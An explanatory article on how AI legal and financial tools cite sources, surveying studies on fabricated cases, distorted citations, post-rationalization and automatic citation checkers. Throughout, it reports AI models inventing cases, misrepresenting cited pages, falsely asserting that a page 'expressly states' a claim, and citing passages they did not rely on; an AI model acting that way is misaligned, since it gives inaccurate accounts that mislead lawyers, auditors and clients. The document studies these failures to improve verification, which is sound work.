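Answering a client's question requires applying the quoted rule to the facts, and that step can be wrong even if every quotation is accurate. For example, Article 35 of the Montreal Convention sets a two-year limit for bringing a claim, but no passage states whether a given passenger's claim is late, which depends on the dates. A well-designed tool would therefore present "the Convention sets a two-year limit" as a sourced statement and "this claim is late" as an inference from the limit and the dates.

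### Attaching sources afterwards

In this design, the model writes a draft without citations. Software then splits the draft into claims, searches separately for evidence for each one, and either attaches a passage or marks the claim as unsupported. The software works on any text, including a memo that a trainee wrote without AI.

Search can return a passage that resembles a claim but doesn't support it. For example, a poorly designed system could cite "the firm need not report the breach within 72 hours if no customer is affected" as evidence for "the firm must report the breach within 72 hours". The search also starts from a claim the model has already made, so it is more likely to find passages that agree with the claim than a differently worded rule that limits it.

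Yeginbergen and colleagues included a system of this kind for comparison. On the general questions, it scored 94 for choosing the right document and 75 for choosing the right passage, better than any of their own methods. But those questions had only 1.6 documents each on average, so choosing the right one was easy. On the biomedical questions, which had five documents each, it scored 47 for documents and 17 for passages.

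*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while writing with attaching them afterwards on four datasets, using an 8-billion-parameter model for nearly every method. Human reviewers judged that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of answers with sources attached afterwards and 69% of those with sources cited during writing. Rates of fabricated or out-of-collection citations were high for both, at 37% and 41%. The team recommends attaching sources afterwards for high-stakes work.

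The evidence for that recommendation is weak. The averages include methods that used no retrieved documents, which no law firm should use. Some of the automatic scores are also hard to reconcile. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but only 27% for coverage. By the paper's definitions, 94% correctness requires finding at least 89% of the right citations, and coverage is supposed to measure nearly the same thing. The more dependable finding is that supplying retrieved documents mattered more than the timing of the citations. On the same dataset, supplying them raised the correctness of citations made during writing from 27% to 77%.

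A firm can combine these designs. The model can cite supplied passages as it writes, software can copy out the quotations, and a second search can look for sources for the claims that still have none.

### How finely to cite

A link can lead to a document, a page or a sentence. The tool described in OpenAI's *File search* cites each file by name and number, but by default it doesn't return the passages it retrieved. If the file is a 300-page rulebook, the reader has to search it again. Google links a specific part of a Gemini answer to a web page's address and title, so the reader can see which claim the page is meant to support but not where on the page to look. Anthropic's citation feature gives page numbers for PDFs and exact character positions for plain text. It can't cite scanned PDFs without extractable text, which rules out many old contracts and court exhibits until someone converts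 them.

It is sometimes better to show more than the smallest passage that supports a claim. OpenAI's guide uses a sample staff handbook in which line 1 allows remote work up to three days a week, line 2 allows more with a manager's approval, and line 3 provides for exceptions. The answer "employees may work remotely at most three days a week" looks correct if it links only to line 1, because the highlighted sentence seems to confirm it. A better display would highlight line 1 and show the lines around it. For statutes, it could also include the definitions and the opening words of a list, which STARA already attaches to each passage for the model to use.

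### Linking a figure to its cells and calculation

Financial advice adds a difficulty, because many of the numbers in it appear in no source. Suppose a draft states that a company's operating margin rose from 12.0% to 13.5%. The annual report might contain neither percentage, only a table like this:

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 800.0 | 840.0 |
| Operating income | 96.0 | 113.4 |

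The claim depends on four cells and two divisions, 96.0 ÷ 800.0 = 12.0% and 113.4 ÷ 840.0 = 13.5%. A check for matching text would fail because "13.5%" isn't in the report. A useful link would record the formula and each cell's filing, table, row, column and unit, so that a reader who clicks on 13.5% sees 113.4 ÷ 840.0 and can open the source cell for either number. Ordinary software should do the division, because a language model can make arithmetic mistakes.

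A reviewer who can see the cells and formula can catch several common mistakes. The model may have read the wrong year's column or used an "adjusted" income figure from another table. It may have taken the 2024 numbers from the original report even though the company later restated them. Or it may have written that the margin rose "by 1.5%" when it rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 12.5%.

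The citation features described above don't provide all this alone. A reader given only a page number has to find four cells among perhaps a hundred. In the earlier version of its page, Anthropic told developers to convert spreadsheets to plain text, which can separate a number from its headings. Developers can avoid this by supplying each row, with its headings, as a separate block that the model can cite. US listed companies also tag the figures in their financial statements with machine-readable labels for the item, period and unit, so a link can identify a figure without relying on the page layout. The application would still have to record the calculation. None of the tests of citation designs described above covers financial tables, so they provide little evidence of how often a model would pick the right cell.

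### Scoring citations: existence, fidelity and applicability

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, score each citation from 0 to 1 for existence (E), fidelity to the source (F) and applicability to the claim (A). The trust score for a whole report is the average of the products over its N citations:

trust = (E₁F₁A₁ + E₂F₂A₂ + … + E_N F_N A_N) ÷ N

Multiplying the three scores gives no credit to a citation that fails completely on any of them. Partial failures score 0.5. These include a law that is no longer in force, a description that omits a key condition, and a source that supports only part of the claim.

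Suppose an answer to the airline passenger's question contains three citations:

| Source | Claim in the answer | E | F | A | E × F × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Convention, Article 35 | The right to damages ends after two years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bankruptcy Code, section 108(c) | The section keeps deadlines open during a bankruptcy, so the passenger can still sue | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
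| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* | A court has held that bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The answer's description of section 108(c) omits the cut-off 30 days after notice that the halt has ended, so the citation loses half its fidelity score. It also loses half its applicability score, because the section covers only some deadlines and the answer doesn't show that the Convention's limit is one of them. *Varghese* doesn't exist, so that citation scores 0. The trust score is (1 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.42. A checker that tested only whether each source exists would have passed two of the three citations.

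Li and colleagues describe several kinds of real failure. One report relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation" that the researchers could not find in any legal source. Another cited a genuine judgment for the view that a clause in a family property agreement was a gift contract, but this was one party's argument, which the court had rejected. A third claimed that a donor can't use the ordinary right to revoke a gift made in a divorce agreement, and cited an article of China's former Contract Law. That article lets donors revoke gifts before transferring them, with a few exceptions, and doesn't mention divorce.

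A report can score well on this average without being well sourced. Adding seven sound citations for uncontroversial background to the passenger's answer would raise its score from 0.42 to about 0.83, even with the invented case still in place. A description that the checker lacks the material to verify gets full marks whether or not it is accurate, and a report with no citations scores 1, the maximum. For this reason Li and colleagues also score *coverage*, meaning how fully a report deals with the issues set for it, and *support*, meaning how much legal authority it offers. Farui, a legal assistant from Alibaba, had the highest trust score of the seven systems they compared, 0.91, but its support score was only 0.03.

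### More evidence, less reliable citations

LegalCiteTrust consists of 72 research tasks in Chinese law. To see what search adds, Li and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, progressively more tools.

| Search tools | Support | Trust | Case citations in all 72 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Legislation | 0.34 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Legislation and cases | 0.49 | 0.74 | 146 |
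| Legislation, cases and the web | 0.42 | 0.74 | 73 |

Adding case search raised support from 0.34 to 0.49 and lowered trust from 0.80 to 0.74. The model's citations of legislation stayed about as reliable as before. Trust fell mainly because of the new case citations, which averaged 0.80 for existence, 0.81 for fidelity and 0.83 for applicability. The checker couldn't match 29 of these 146 citations to any judgment, although some may be real cases missing from its databases. Judgments are also harder to describe than legislation, because they include arguments that the court rejects.

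The trust score fell after case search was added, but the reports also gained sound citations. Multiplying the number of citations by the trust score gives roughly 640 sound citations out of 807 before the change and 740 out of 995 after it, a gain of around 100 sound citations and 90 unsound ones. That could help a lawyer who checks every case but hurt one who doesn't.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the 95% ranges for the two trust scores overlap slightly (0.76 to 0.83 and 0.71 to 0.77). A model did most of the judging, though it agreed closely with a legal expert. The team chose tasks that call for many citations. A version for common-law countries would have to consider whether a precedent is binding and whether a later court has overruled it.

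Even when a high percentage of citations are sound, most documents can contain a faulty one. If each of a document's 20 citations has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that to 95% would require each citation to be sound about 99.7% of the time. In practice, faults tend to cluster in some documents, so more documents are free of them than this calculation predicts.

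### CiteTrace: faithful to the wrong source

The E × F × A score doesn't measure whether a source is worth relying on. A marketing blog would score 1 if it exists, supports the claim and is described accurately. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *Verified Misguidance*. They gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects including law and personal finance, and downloaded the cited pages where they could. Their dataset, CiteTrace, contains 761,495 citations that they could evaluate.

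A model acting as judge rated 30.6% of the citations as distorting their source, usually by crediting the page with a claim it didn't contain. It rated 27.1% as coming from a type of source unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. OpenAI's GPT-5 distorted its sources in 42.3% of citations but used unsuitable ones in only 8.0%. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Haiku were 12.3% and 30.1%.

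A reader can't tell from an answer's conclusion how good its citations are. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while those from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations misrepresented the cited page. In fields where bad advice can do serious harm, including medicine and finance, most models used unsuitable sources nearly twice as often as in other fields.

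CiteTrace found at least one flawed citation in 71% to 96% of answers, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per answer and distorted 13.1% of them. If every answer had contained the average number of citations and distortions had been independent, about 83% of answers would have contained at least one distortion. The actual share was 63%, partly because distortions cluster and partly because some answers have far fewer citations than others.

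These rates apply to open web search, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a small model even then, although it agreed well with human reviewers on samples of 200. The team could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because forums, which are often poor sources, blocked the downloads most. That is reasonable for suitability, but the distortion rate could be too high, since a claim can look invented if the download missed the part of the page that supports it. The suitability score comes from a fixed grid of subjects and source types, so a specialist lawyer's blog gets the same score as a hobbyist's.

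The trade-off between the two measures probably isn't inherent. Differences between the five providers explain 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, so the pattern is based on only five companies' search systems and training methods. A legal tool that searches only official legislation and published judgments avoids most unsuitable sources, but it can still misrepresent the sources it cites.

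Links to the open web also break. Depending on the model, between 2% and 16% of citations led to pages that were no longer accessible. One linked to a US government climate report on a site that had closed months earlier. A firm that may have to justify its advice years later should keep a dated copy of each passage it relied on.

### An answer score that ignores citations

Developers often judge a system by a single score for answer quality, and such a score can miss the difference between an evidence-linked answer and an unsupported one. Deußer and colleagues found this with RePASs, the score they used for their Abu Dhabi compliance system. RePASs compares an answer with the retrieved passages in three ways, each on a scale of 0 to 1:

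- *Entailment* (E) measures how strongly each sentence of the answer follows from its best-matching sentence in the passages.
- *Contradiction* (C) measures how strongly each sentence of the answer conflicts with the sentence it conflicts with most.
- *Obligation coverage* (OC) is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer includes.

RePASs = (E − C + OC + 1) ÷ 3

Here, E stands for entailment, not existence. Deußer and colleagues then asked two models the same questions without giving them any passages, and scored the answers against passages the models had never received.

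| Model and setting | Entailment | Contradiction | Obligation coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, closed-book | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with passages | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Teuken-7B, closed-book | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B, with passages | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

The closed-book answers cited nothing, misstated obligations and left out binding conditions, yet they scored within 0.011 of the answers written from retrieved passages. Vague answers score well on this formula because a sentence such as "firms must maintain adequate systems and controls" follows from something in almost any rulebook and contradicts very little. Qwen's closed-book answers lost 0.132 on obligation coverage but regained 0.108 by contradicting the passages less.

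This compares the closed-book results with those of models that received the passages and a plain instruction. Versions given extra training on retrieved passages scored higher, at 0.725 for Qwen and 0.713 for Teuken. The closed-book tests had fewer questions, 132 and 89 instead of 150. Even with these differences taken into account, the score doesn't measure whether claims are linked to sources, because no part of the formula checks whether an answer cites anything. The extra training could have raised the score simply by teaching the models to list more obligations. Deußer and colleagues recommend always reporting a closed-book result next to the main one. A compliance team choosing a product can ask the vendor for the same comparison.

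## Whether the answer depends on the source it cites

A source can support an answer even if the model didn't rely on it. Suppose the airline passenger's lawyer opens Article 35 of the Montreal Convention and finds the two-year limit. The source exists, the answer describes it accurately, and the passage supports the claim. But many texts about air travel mention this limit, so the model could have learned it in training and then cited a retrieved passage that agreed. In that case, the model might still have answered "two years" if the passage had set a three-year limit.

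*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *citation correctness* from *citation faithfulness*. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. It is faithful if the system also retrieved the source and the source helped cause the model to make the statement. Faithfulness is therefore stricter than fidelity, which requires only an accurate description. The paper uses the term *post-rationalization* for cases where a model answers from memory and then finds a passage to match. For example, when asked for Germany's capital, one model might answer "Berlin" from memory and then find a document to cite, while another reads the answer in a retrieved document. Both can produce the same sentence with the same citation.

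By this definition, a citation added to a finished draft is never faithful, because the model wrote the draft before the search for the source began.

### When the difference matters

A compliance department might keep a system's citations as a record of why it approved each transaction. If the system would have approved the transactions whatever the cited rules said, the record will mislead an auditor who relies on it. Similarly, if an insurer tells a customer that it denied their claim because of a particular clause, but something else in the file led to the denial, the customer may spend months disputing a clause that didn't affect the decision.

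The risk is greatest when the law changes, because the search can return the new text while the model keeps giving the old answer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. On basic topics such as offer and acceptance, they scored between 80% and 100%. On ten cases involving a 2018 reform of court-ordered remedies and related developments, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, and their errors tended to repeat the older law. Ten cases is a small sample, and the topic may be harder for other reasons, but one would expect this pattern from models that rely on memory.

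### Planted words and altered dates

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model Cohere trained to cite sources. They took short phrases from statements it had supported with citations, pasted each phrase into a different passage, and asked the question again. When the statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it had earlier rated that passage relevant without citing it, and 12% of the time if the passage was random.

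Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model and scored every case, including those where the phrase didn't reappear. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. Citations switched in this way for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3% on a set based on other web pages.

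These experiments show that models sometimes choose a citation by matching words, but they don't show where the answer came from, since a model could use the right passage and then cite the wrong one. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused* by changing a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asking the question again. A model that gave the changed fact had used the passages, and one that gave the original had answered from memory.

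Across six small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims still had a citation. The share from memory depended on how much the date in the passage had been changed. For one model, it was 4.6% for changes of two to five years and 16.3% for changes of more than a century, presumably because an absurd date is easier to reject. In about a quarter of cases, one model did what an adviser would want, giving both the date in the passage and the date it had learned in training, and flagging that the source looked wrong.

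### The authority-swap test

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, applied a similar idea to legal verdicts. Their test works like this:

1. Take the facts of a case. In the paper's illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent.
2. Ask a model whether the facts violate Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step, name the authority it relies on, and finish with a verdict.
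3. Ask again with the same facts, but replace Article 8 with Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment.
4. Compare the verdicts. Here a model that applies each article should find a violation of Article 8 and none of Article 3.

The team tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. Their verdicts changed less consistently, as these ranges across models show:

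| Material | What the researchers changed | Verdicts changed, main sample | Verdicts changed, cases whose correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Convention article | 31.0%–58.6% | 21.4%–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Subject area | 30.0%–76.7% | 33.3%–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3%–50.0% | 50.0%–66.7% |
| Holdings of US courts | Name of the cited case | 0.0%–21.7% | Not tested |

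A high naming rate shows little more than that the models followed instructions. The question already contained the authority and the prompt told the models to name one, so most repeated it in their first sentence. The gap between how often they named the authority and how often they changed their answer is therefore easy to overinterpret.

The most striking figures, 0% to 21.7%, are the weakest evidence. For that test, the researchers replaced a precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text and the five possible answers unchanged. The text can identify the right holding without the name, so a careful lawyer would often pick the same answer both times.

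In the other tests, too, an unchanged verdict can be correct. If a court merely took too long to hear a commercial dispute, the facts probably violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, so "no violation" is correct under both. The main samples included cases with the same correct answer under both authorities, so even a perfect model would have scored below 100%.

The cases whose correct answers differ avoid this problem. In the human rights version, the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles. A model that gets both questions right must change its verdict, and if it doesn't, one of its two answers is wrong. If each answer has an independent probability *p* of being right, the expected share of changed verdicts is

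*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Apart from random variation, a model that ignored the article would change no verdicts, and one that guessed would change half of them. Qwen3-8B was right on 89% of the human rights questions it answered in the main sample. At that accuracy on both articles, it would have changed about 80% of its verdicts on the cleaner cases, but it changed 48%. This estimate is rough because the cleaner cases may be harder, but ordinary mistakes alone don't easily explain such a large gap.

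Some of the changes were probably noise, since between 14% and 23% of verdicts also changed when the researchers reworded the question without altering its meaning.

The samples were small, with about 30 cases per condition and only 10 to 12 for the cleaner test on confidentiality agreements. For Qwen3-14B, the 95% range on the human rights cases was 14% to 48%. The models were also much smaller than the best commercial ones, and size had no consistent effect among them. The 70-billion-parameter model changed 77% of its verdicts on the Supreme Court material, the highest figure in the study, but only 40% on the human rights cases.

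Sadhu and colleagues also checked whether a model had decided on its answer before naming its authority. They used the model's internal numbers at the end of each sentence to estimate which answer it was leaning towards, and found no sign of an earlier decision. But the models usually named the authority in the first sentence, before the first measurement, so the method could hardly have detected one.

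Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found some evidence the other way with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that had been used in earlier studies of US federal judges, and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. This is only one fictional case, but it shows that a model's verdict can depend heavily on legal authority.

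### Compliance verdicts without the rule

Compliance systems often receive the governing rule along with the facts. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rule affects the answer. They used five models and cases from 20 areas, including data protection, money laundering and the policies of online platforms. They kept the facts fixed and deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or reversed its duties by changing "must" to "must not".

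On average across these changes, the models altered 1% to 9% of their verdicts. The model that altered the fewest was a content-safety model that the researchers had adapted for the task, and it performed barely better than chance. The four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the rule and 88% to 92% without it.

The most likely explanation is that most of the cases were easy. A model doesn't need the text of a rule to recognize a violation when a firm spends its clients' money on office furniture. The accuracy scores are genuine, but they don't show that the system would correctly apply an unfamiliar rule, or a familiar one that had been amended.

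The researchers then isolated cases in which deleting the rule had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In these cases, replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 73% to 78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. A high figure was likely, because the replacement also removes the original rule and these cases were chosen for their sensitivity to its removal. The researchers nonetheless present the figure as evidence that models do follow the rule where it matters. Reversing the duties is more informative, and it changed only 33% to 52% of verdicts, on 31 to 53 cases per model. The models may have been responding to the rule's subject more than to what it required.

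These results are less damning for real products because the standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, about 50 words, and so sometimes omitted the decisive clause. Another prompt supplied the full rule and told the model to quote the most relevant clause before answering. On the cases where verdicts hadn't responded to any change in the rule, no model's accuracy improved significantly, and one model's fell by 2.8 percentage points. Accuracy on those cases was already above 90% for at least two of the models, which left little room for improvement, and the researchers didn't report whether verdicts became more sensitive to the rule. Quoting a clause before giving a verdict also doesn't prove that the model based its verdict on that clause.

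### Following a source too readily

Models can also depend on a source too much. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws affect one another, for example whether one act repeals another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% with the genuine legal texts. When the researchers supplied texts with misleading alterations, such as different dates or exceptions, accuracy fell to 14.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The prompt had told the model it could discount misleading material.

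These results are compatible with the compliance study. Few training texts discuss whether one obscure EU act extends another, so the model has little to rely on besides the supplied documents. Abbas and colleagues found a similar pattern in one model, which drew 13.2% of its claims from memory when it could state the fact without any passages, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. If this holds for legal tools, ignoring a source is most dangerous for well-known rules that have recently changed, and trusting a bad source is most dangerous in obscure areas, where the adviser is also least likely to notice the error.

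### Does a reader who checks the source need to know?

A lawyer may reasonably reply that it doesn't matter whether the answer depends on the source it cites. Courts judge a brief by whether its authorities support its arguments, and a lawyer who thinks of the argument first and finds the case later has done nothing wrong. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. Article 35 sets a two-year limit, so it confirms an answer that gives that limit, however the model arrived at it.

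For claims that restate a source, the reply is largely right. If the Convention changed to three years and the model still wrote "two", a lawyer who opened the new text would see the mismatch. The altered-date experiment supports this, since none of the 35 claims that one model made from memory matched the date in the passage it cited.

Checking the cited sources seldom reveals an omission, though, and a model that starts with a conclusion may leave out passages that contradict it.

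It also helps less when the answer applies a broad standard to particular facts, such as whether a firm's anti-fraud controls are adequate. A reviewer has to judge that independently and shouldn't treat an accurate citation of the standard as evidence that the model applied it carefully.

The reply fails altogether when a system makes thousands of decisions that nobody reads individually, so the firm needs to test directly whether the answers depend on the cited sources. *ProvenAI* (2026) does this by removing one source at a time to see whether the answer or its citations change. But if two passages state the same rule, removing either may change nothing. Altering the rule is usually more informative, if someone has worked out the correct answer under each version. For example, a bank could take past transactions of $8,000, change the reporting threshold in the supplied rule from $10,000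 to $5,000, and check that every verdict changes. It could then reword the rule without changing the threshold and check that the verdicts stay the same.

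## Checking citations automatically

Software can check every citation in a draft by looking up the source, matching any quotation against the text, and consulting a record of repealed laws and overruled cases. Deciding whether the passage supports the claim requires reading, so developers usually give that task to another language model. These checks can find faulty citations in a particular memo, whereas changing a rule and rerunning old cases only tests whether a system generally uses its sources.

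### Does the source exist?

A lookup has to recognise the same source under different abbreviations. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, did this for Italian tax judgments. They had a model list the authorities that each judgment relied on, and then used ordinary software to check that each one appeared in the judgment:

1. The software looks for the exact text of the citation, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
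2. If that fails, it converts the citation to a standard identifier and looks for the same identifier among the judgment's own citations.
3. If that fails too, it looks for the document's number with the year within 100 characters of it.
4. It deletes any citation that fails all three tests.

General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no identifier, so the software accepted them only if they appeared both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles drawn up by experts. Across 50 judgments, the model produced 264 references, of which 31 were invented or weren't legal principles. The software removed 29 of the 31, along with 7 of the 233 valid references. The two it missed were invented court decisions that named the wrong court but had a number and year matching figures in the judgment.

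Checking a brief is harder, because a brief can cite any of millions of decisions and no free US database holds them all. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave models access to CourtListener, the Free Law Project's collection of court records. Their test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed 40 of the others by searching elsewhere. A checker should therefore report a failed lookup as "not found" instead of "fabricated". A failed search is stronger evidence of fabrication in Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly complete coverage of cases since 2001.

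The lookup should also compare case names. Liu and colleagues give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at volume 995, page 348 of a series of federal reports. That page exists, but the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. A checker that looked up only the volume and page would pass the citation.

This check is still necessary, even though models have improved. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default ChatGPT models. The share of citations with no matching case fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

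### Does it contain the quoted words?

Text matching catches invented and altered quotations, once the software has removed differences in formatting. It misses accurate quotations that leave out an exception or come from an argument the court rejected.

Developers sometimes use a model to check quotations, which is a mistake when the source text is available. Liu and colleagues planted misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms. GPT-5 found 95% of them and weaker models found about half, whereas an exact text comparison would find them all.

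Page numbers are harder to check. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, because the standard page numbers often come from commercial publishers. GPT-5 found only 53% of the wrong page numbers Liu and colleagues planted.

### Is it still good law?

Software can look up whether a provision of legislation is in force. Li and colleagues built this into the existence part of their E × F × A score. But a simple check against current law can flag correct citations as errors. For example, advice about a French company's 2019 tax bill should cite the 31% rate, even though that version of the article is no longer in force. The checker therefore needs the date of the events as well as the citation.

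The equivalent tool for judgments is a citator. CourtListener doesn't record whether a precedent is still good law, so a checker that relies on it can confirm that a case exists and that the draft describes it accurately, but miss that the case has been overruled. Commercial citators fill this gap, but their warnings still need interpretation because a later court may have overruled a case on only one point. A new statute can also displace a judgment without mentioning it.

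Courts often criticise an earlier case or *distinguish* it, meaning that they explain why it doesn't apply. In a small test, Verma replaced sound citations with cases that the originally cited opinion had criticised or distinguished. Depending on the model, the AI caught 68% to 100% of the swaps, but some models also rejected many sound citations. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 74% of the sound citations in the group involving distinguished cases. Each group contained fewer than 40 citations, so these figures are rough.

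### Does the passage support the claim?

Verma's main experiment tested whether models could do this last check on citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the cited text, or just the cited page if the citation gave a page number. The model had to say whether the source supported the claim and explain why.

Some citations were left as the lawyers and judges had written them. In others, Verma planted one of three errors. The easiest to spot replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document. A harder version used another case cited in the same document, and the hardest kept the right case but changed the page. The results below are ranges across fourteen model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

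| | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Caught: case from an unrelated document | 95%–100% | 93%–100% |
| Caught: another case from the same document | 74%–93% | Not tested |
| Caught: right case, wrong page | 37%–61% | 52%–83% |
| Sound citations wrongly flagged | 4%–44% | 5%–52% |

A wrong page number is a fairly minor mistake, since a lawyer who turns to it may find the right passage a few pages away. It matters here because it shows whether the model checks the claim against the text it was given. The same problem arises when a brief cites a real and relevant case for something that isn't in it.

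The labels aren't perfect. Three legal analysts reviewed samples of 23 citations from each collection, and on average they agreed with the labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the altered citations may still have supported their claims, which would make the true detection rates somewhat higher.

### Why models accept the wrong page

Models tend to accept a page as support for a claim if both concern the same topic, and two pages of the same judgment usually concern the same dispute and often the same statute. In one example, a court cited page 364 of an opinion about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino for the principle that statements must be read in context. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and quoted as evidence a sentence about context that isn't on page 371.

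In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, it wrote in its explanation that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that isn't there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have little reason to doubt it.

A text search of the cited page would have caught many of these mistakes. Among the errors GPT-5 missed where the original paragraph contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page in 92% of cases. Developers could also require the judging model to copy out the words that support the claim, and have software reject any that don't appear in the source. The model could still copy out a real but irrelevant sentence, though a reviewer would notice that more easily than a false assurance that the source supports the claim.

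### What the figures mean for one document

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a brief contains 40 citations, of which 4 are faulty, and that all four faults are as hard to detect as Verma's wrong pages. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of those wrong pages and wrongly flagged 13.1% of sound citations. At those rates, it would catch about 2.4 faults (4 × 0.598), miss 1.6 and raise about 4.7 false alarms (36 × 0.131). Of its roughly 7 flags, 2 or 3 would be correct.

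Verma also tried a stricter prompt. It told the model to look for any quoted words, not to accept a page merely for being on the right topic, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless the words are there. The table applies the results for two models to the same 40 citations:

| Checker | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
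| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter prompt | 2.9 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 53% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes models flag more citations of all kinds, without making them better at picking out the bad ones. That fits GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 is a partial exception. With the stricter prompt, the share of wrong-page citations it caught rose by 15 percentage points, while the share of sound citations it flagged rose by only one. A firm should therefore test a prompt on the model it uses.

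Flags are also less reliable when fewer citations are faulty. If only one of the 40 citations were faulty, GPT-5.4 with the original prompt would still raise about 6 flags, and only about one in ten flags would be right. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop taking flags seriously.

### Contradicted claims and missing ones

Models are much better at checking a claim when it is false of the whole judgment than when it is false only of one page. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this with 3,396 short descriptions of decisions by New York's highest court, written like the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime is a bail-qualifying offense". A model wrote accurate descriptions, then altered versions that either contradicted the judgment, for example by reversing its outcome, or added something the judgment didn't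 address.

Seven models read the full judgments and labelled each description as supported, contradicted or not found. Their accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. On average, they labelled 4.3% of the contradicted descriptions as supported, compared with 15.4% of the descriptions that the judgment didn't address. Llama 3.3, an older model, raised the second average considerably because it labelled 49% of the unaddressed descriptions as supported. The other six averaged about 10%, still well above their rate for contradicted descriptions.

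Contradictions are easier to find than unsupported claims because a single sentence in the judgment can reveal one. To conclude that a judgment doesn't address something, a model has to read all of it without filling the gap from memory. One description referred to a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the judgment gave only the section number of the traffic law. Most models accepted the description because their training had covered that section. Many lawyers would accept it too, so counting this as an error is harsh. But relying on memory would cause errors if the section had since changed.

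Some models also confused the majority opinion with a dissent. When Demir and Canbaz attributed the court's ruling to a dissenting judge, or a dissent to the court, two of the seven models caught only 77% of the swaps. Citing a dissent as the court's decision is a serious mistake, and the text will seem to support the claim unless the reader notices whose opinion it is.

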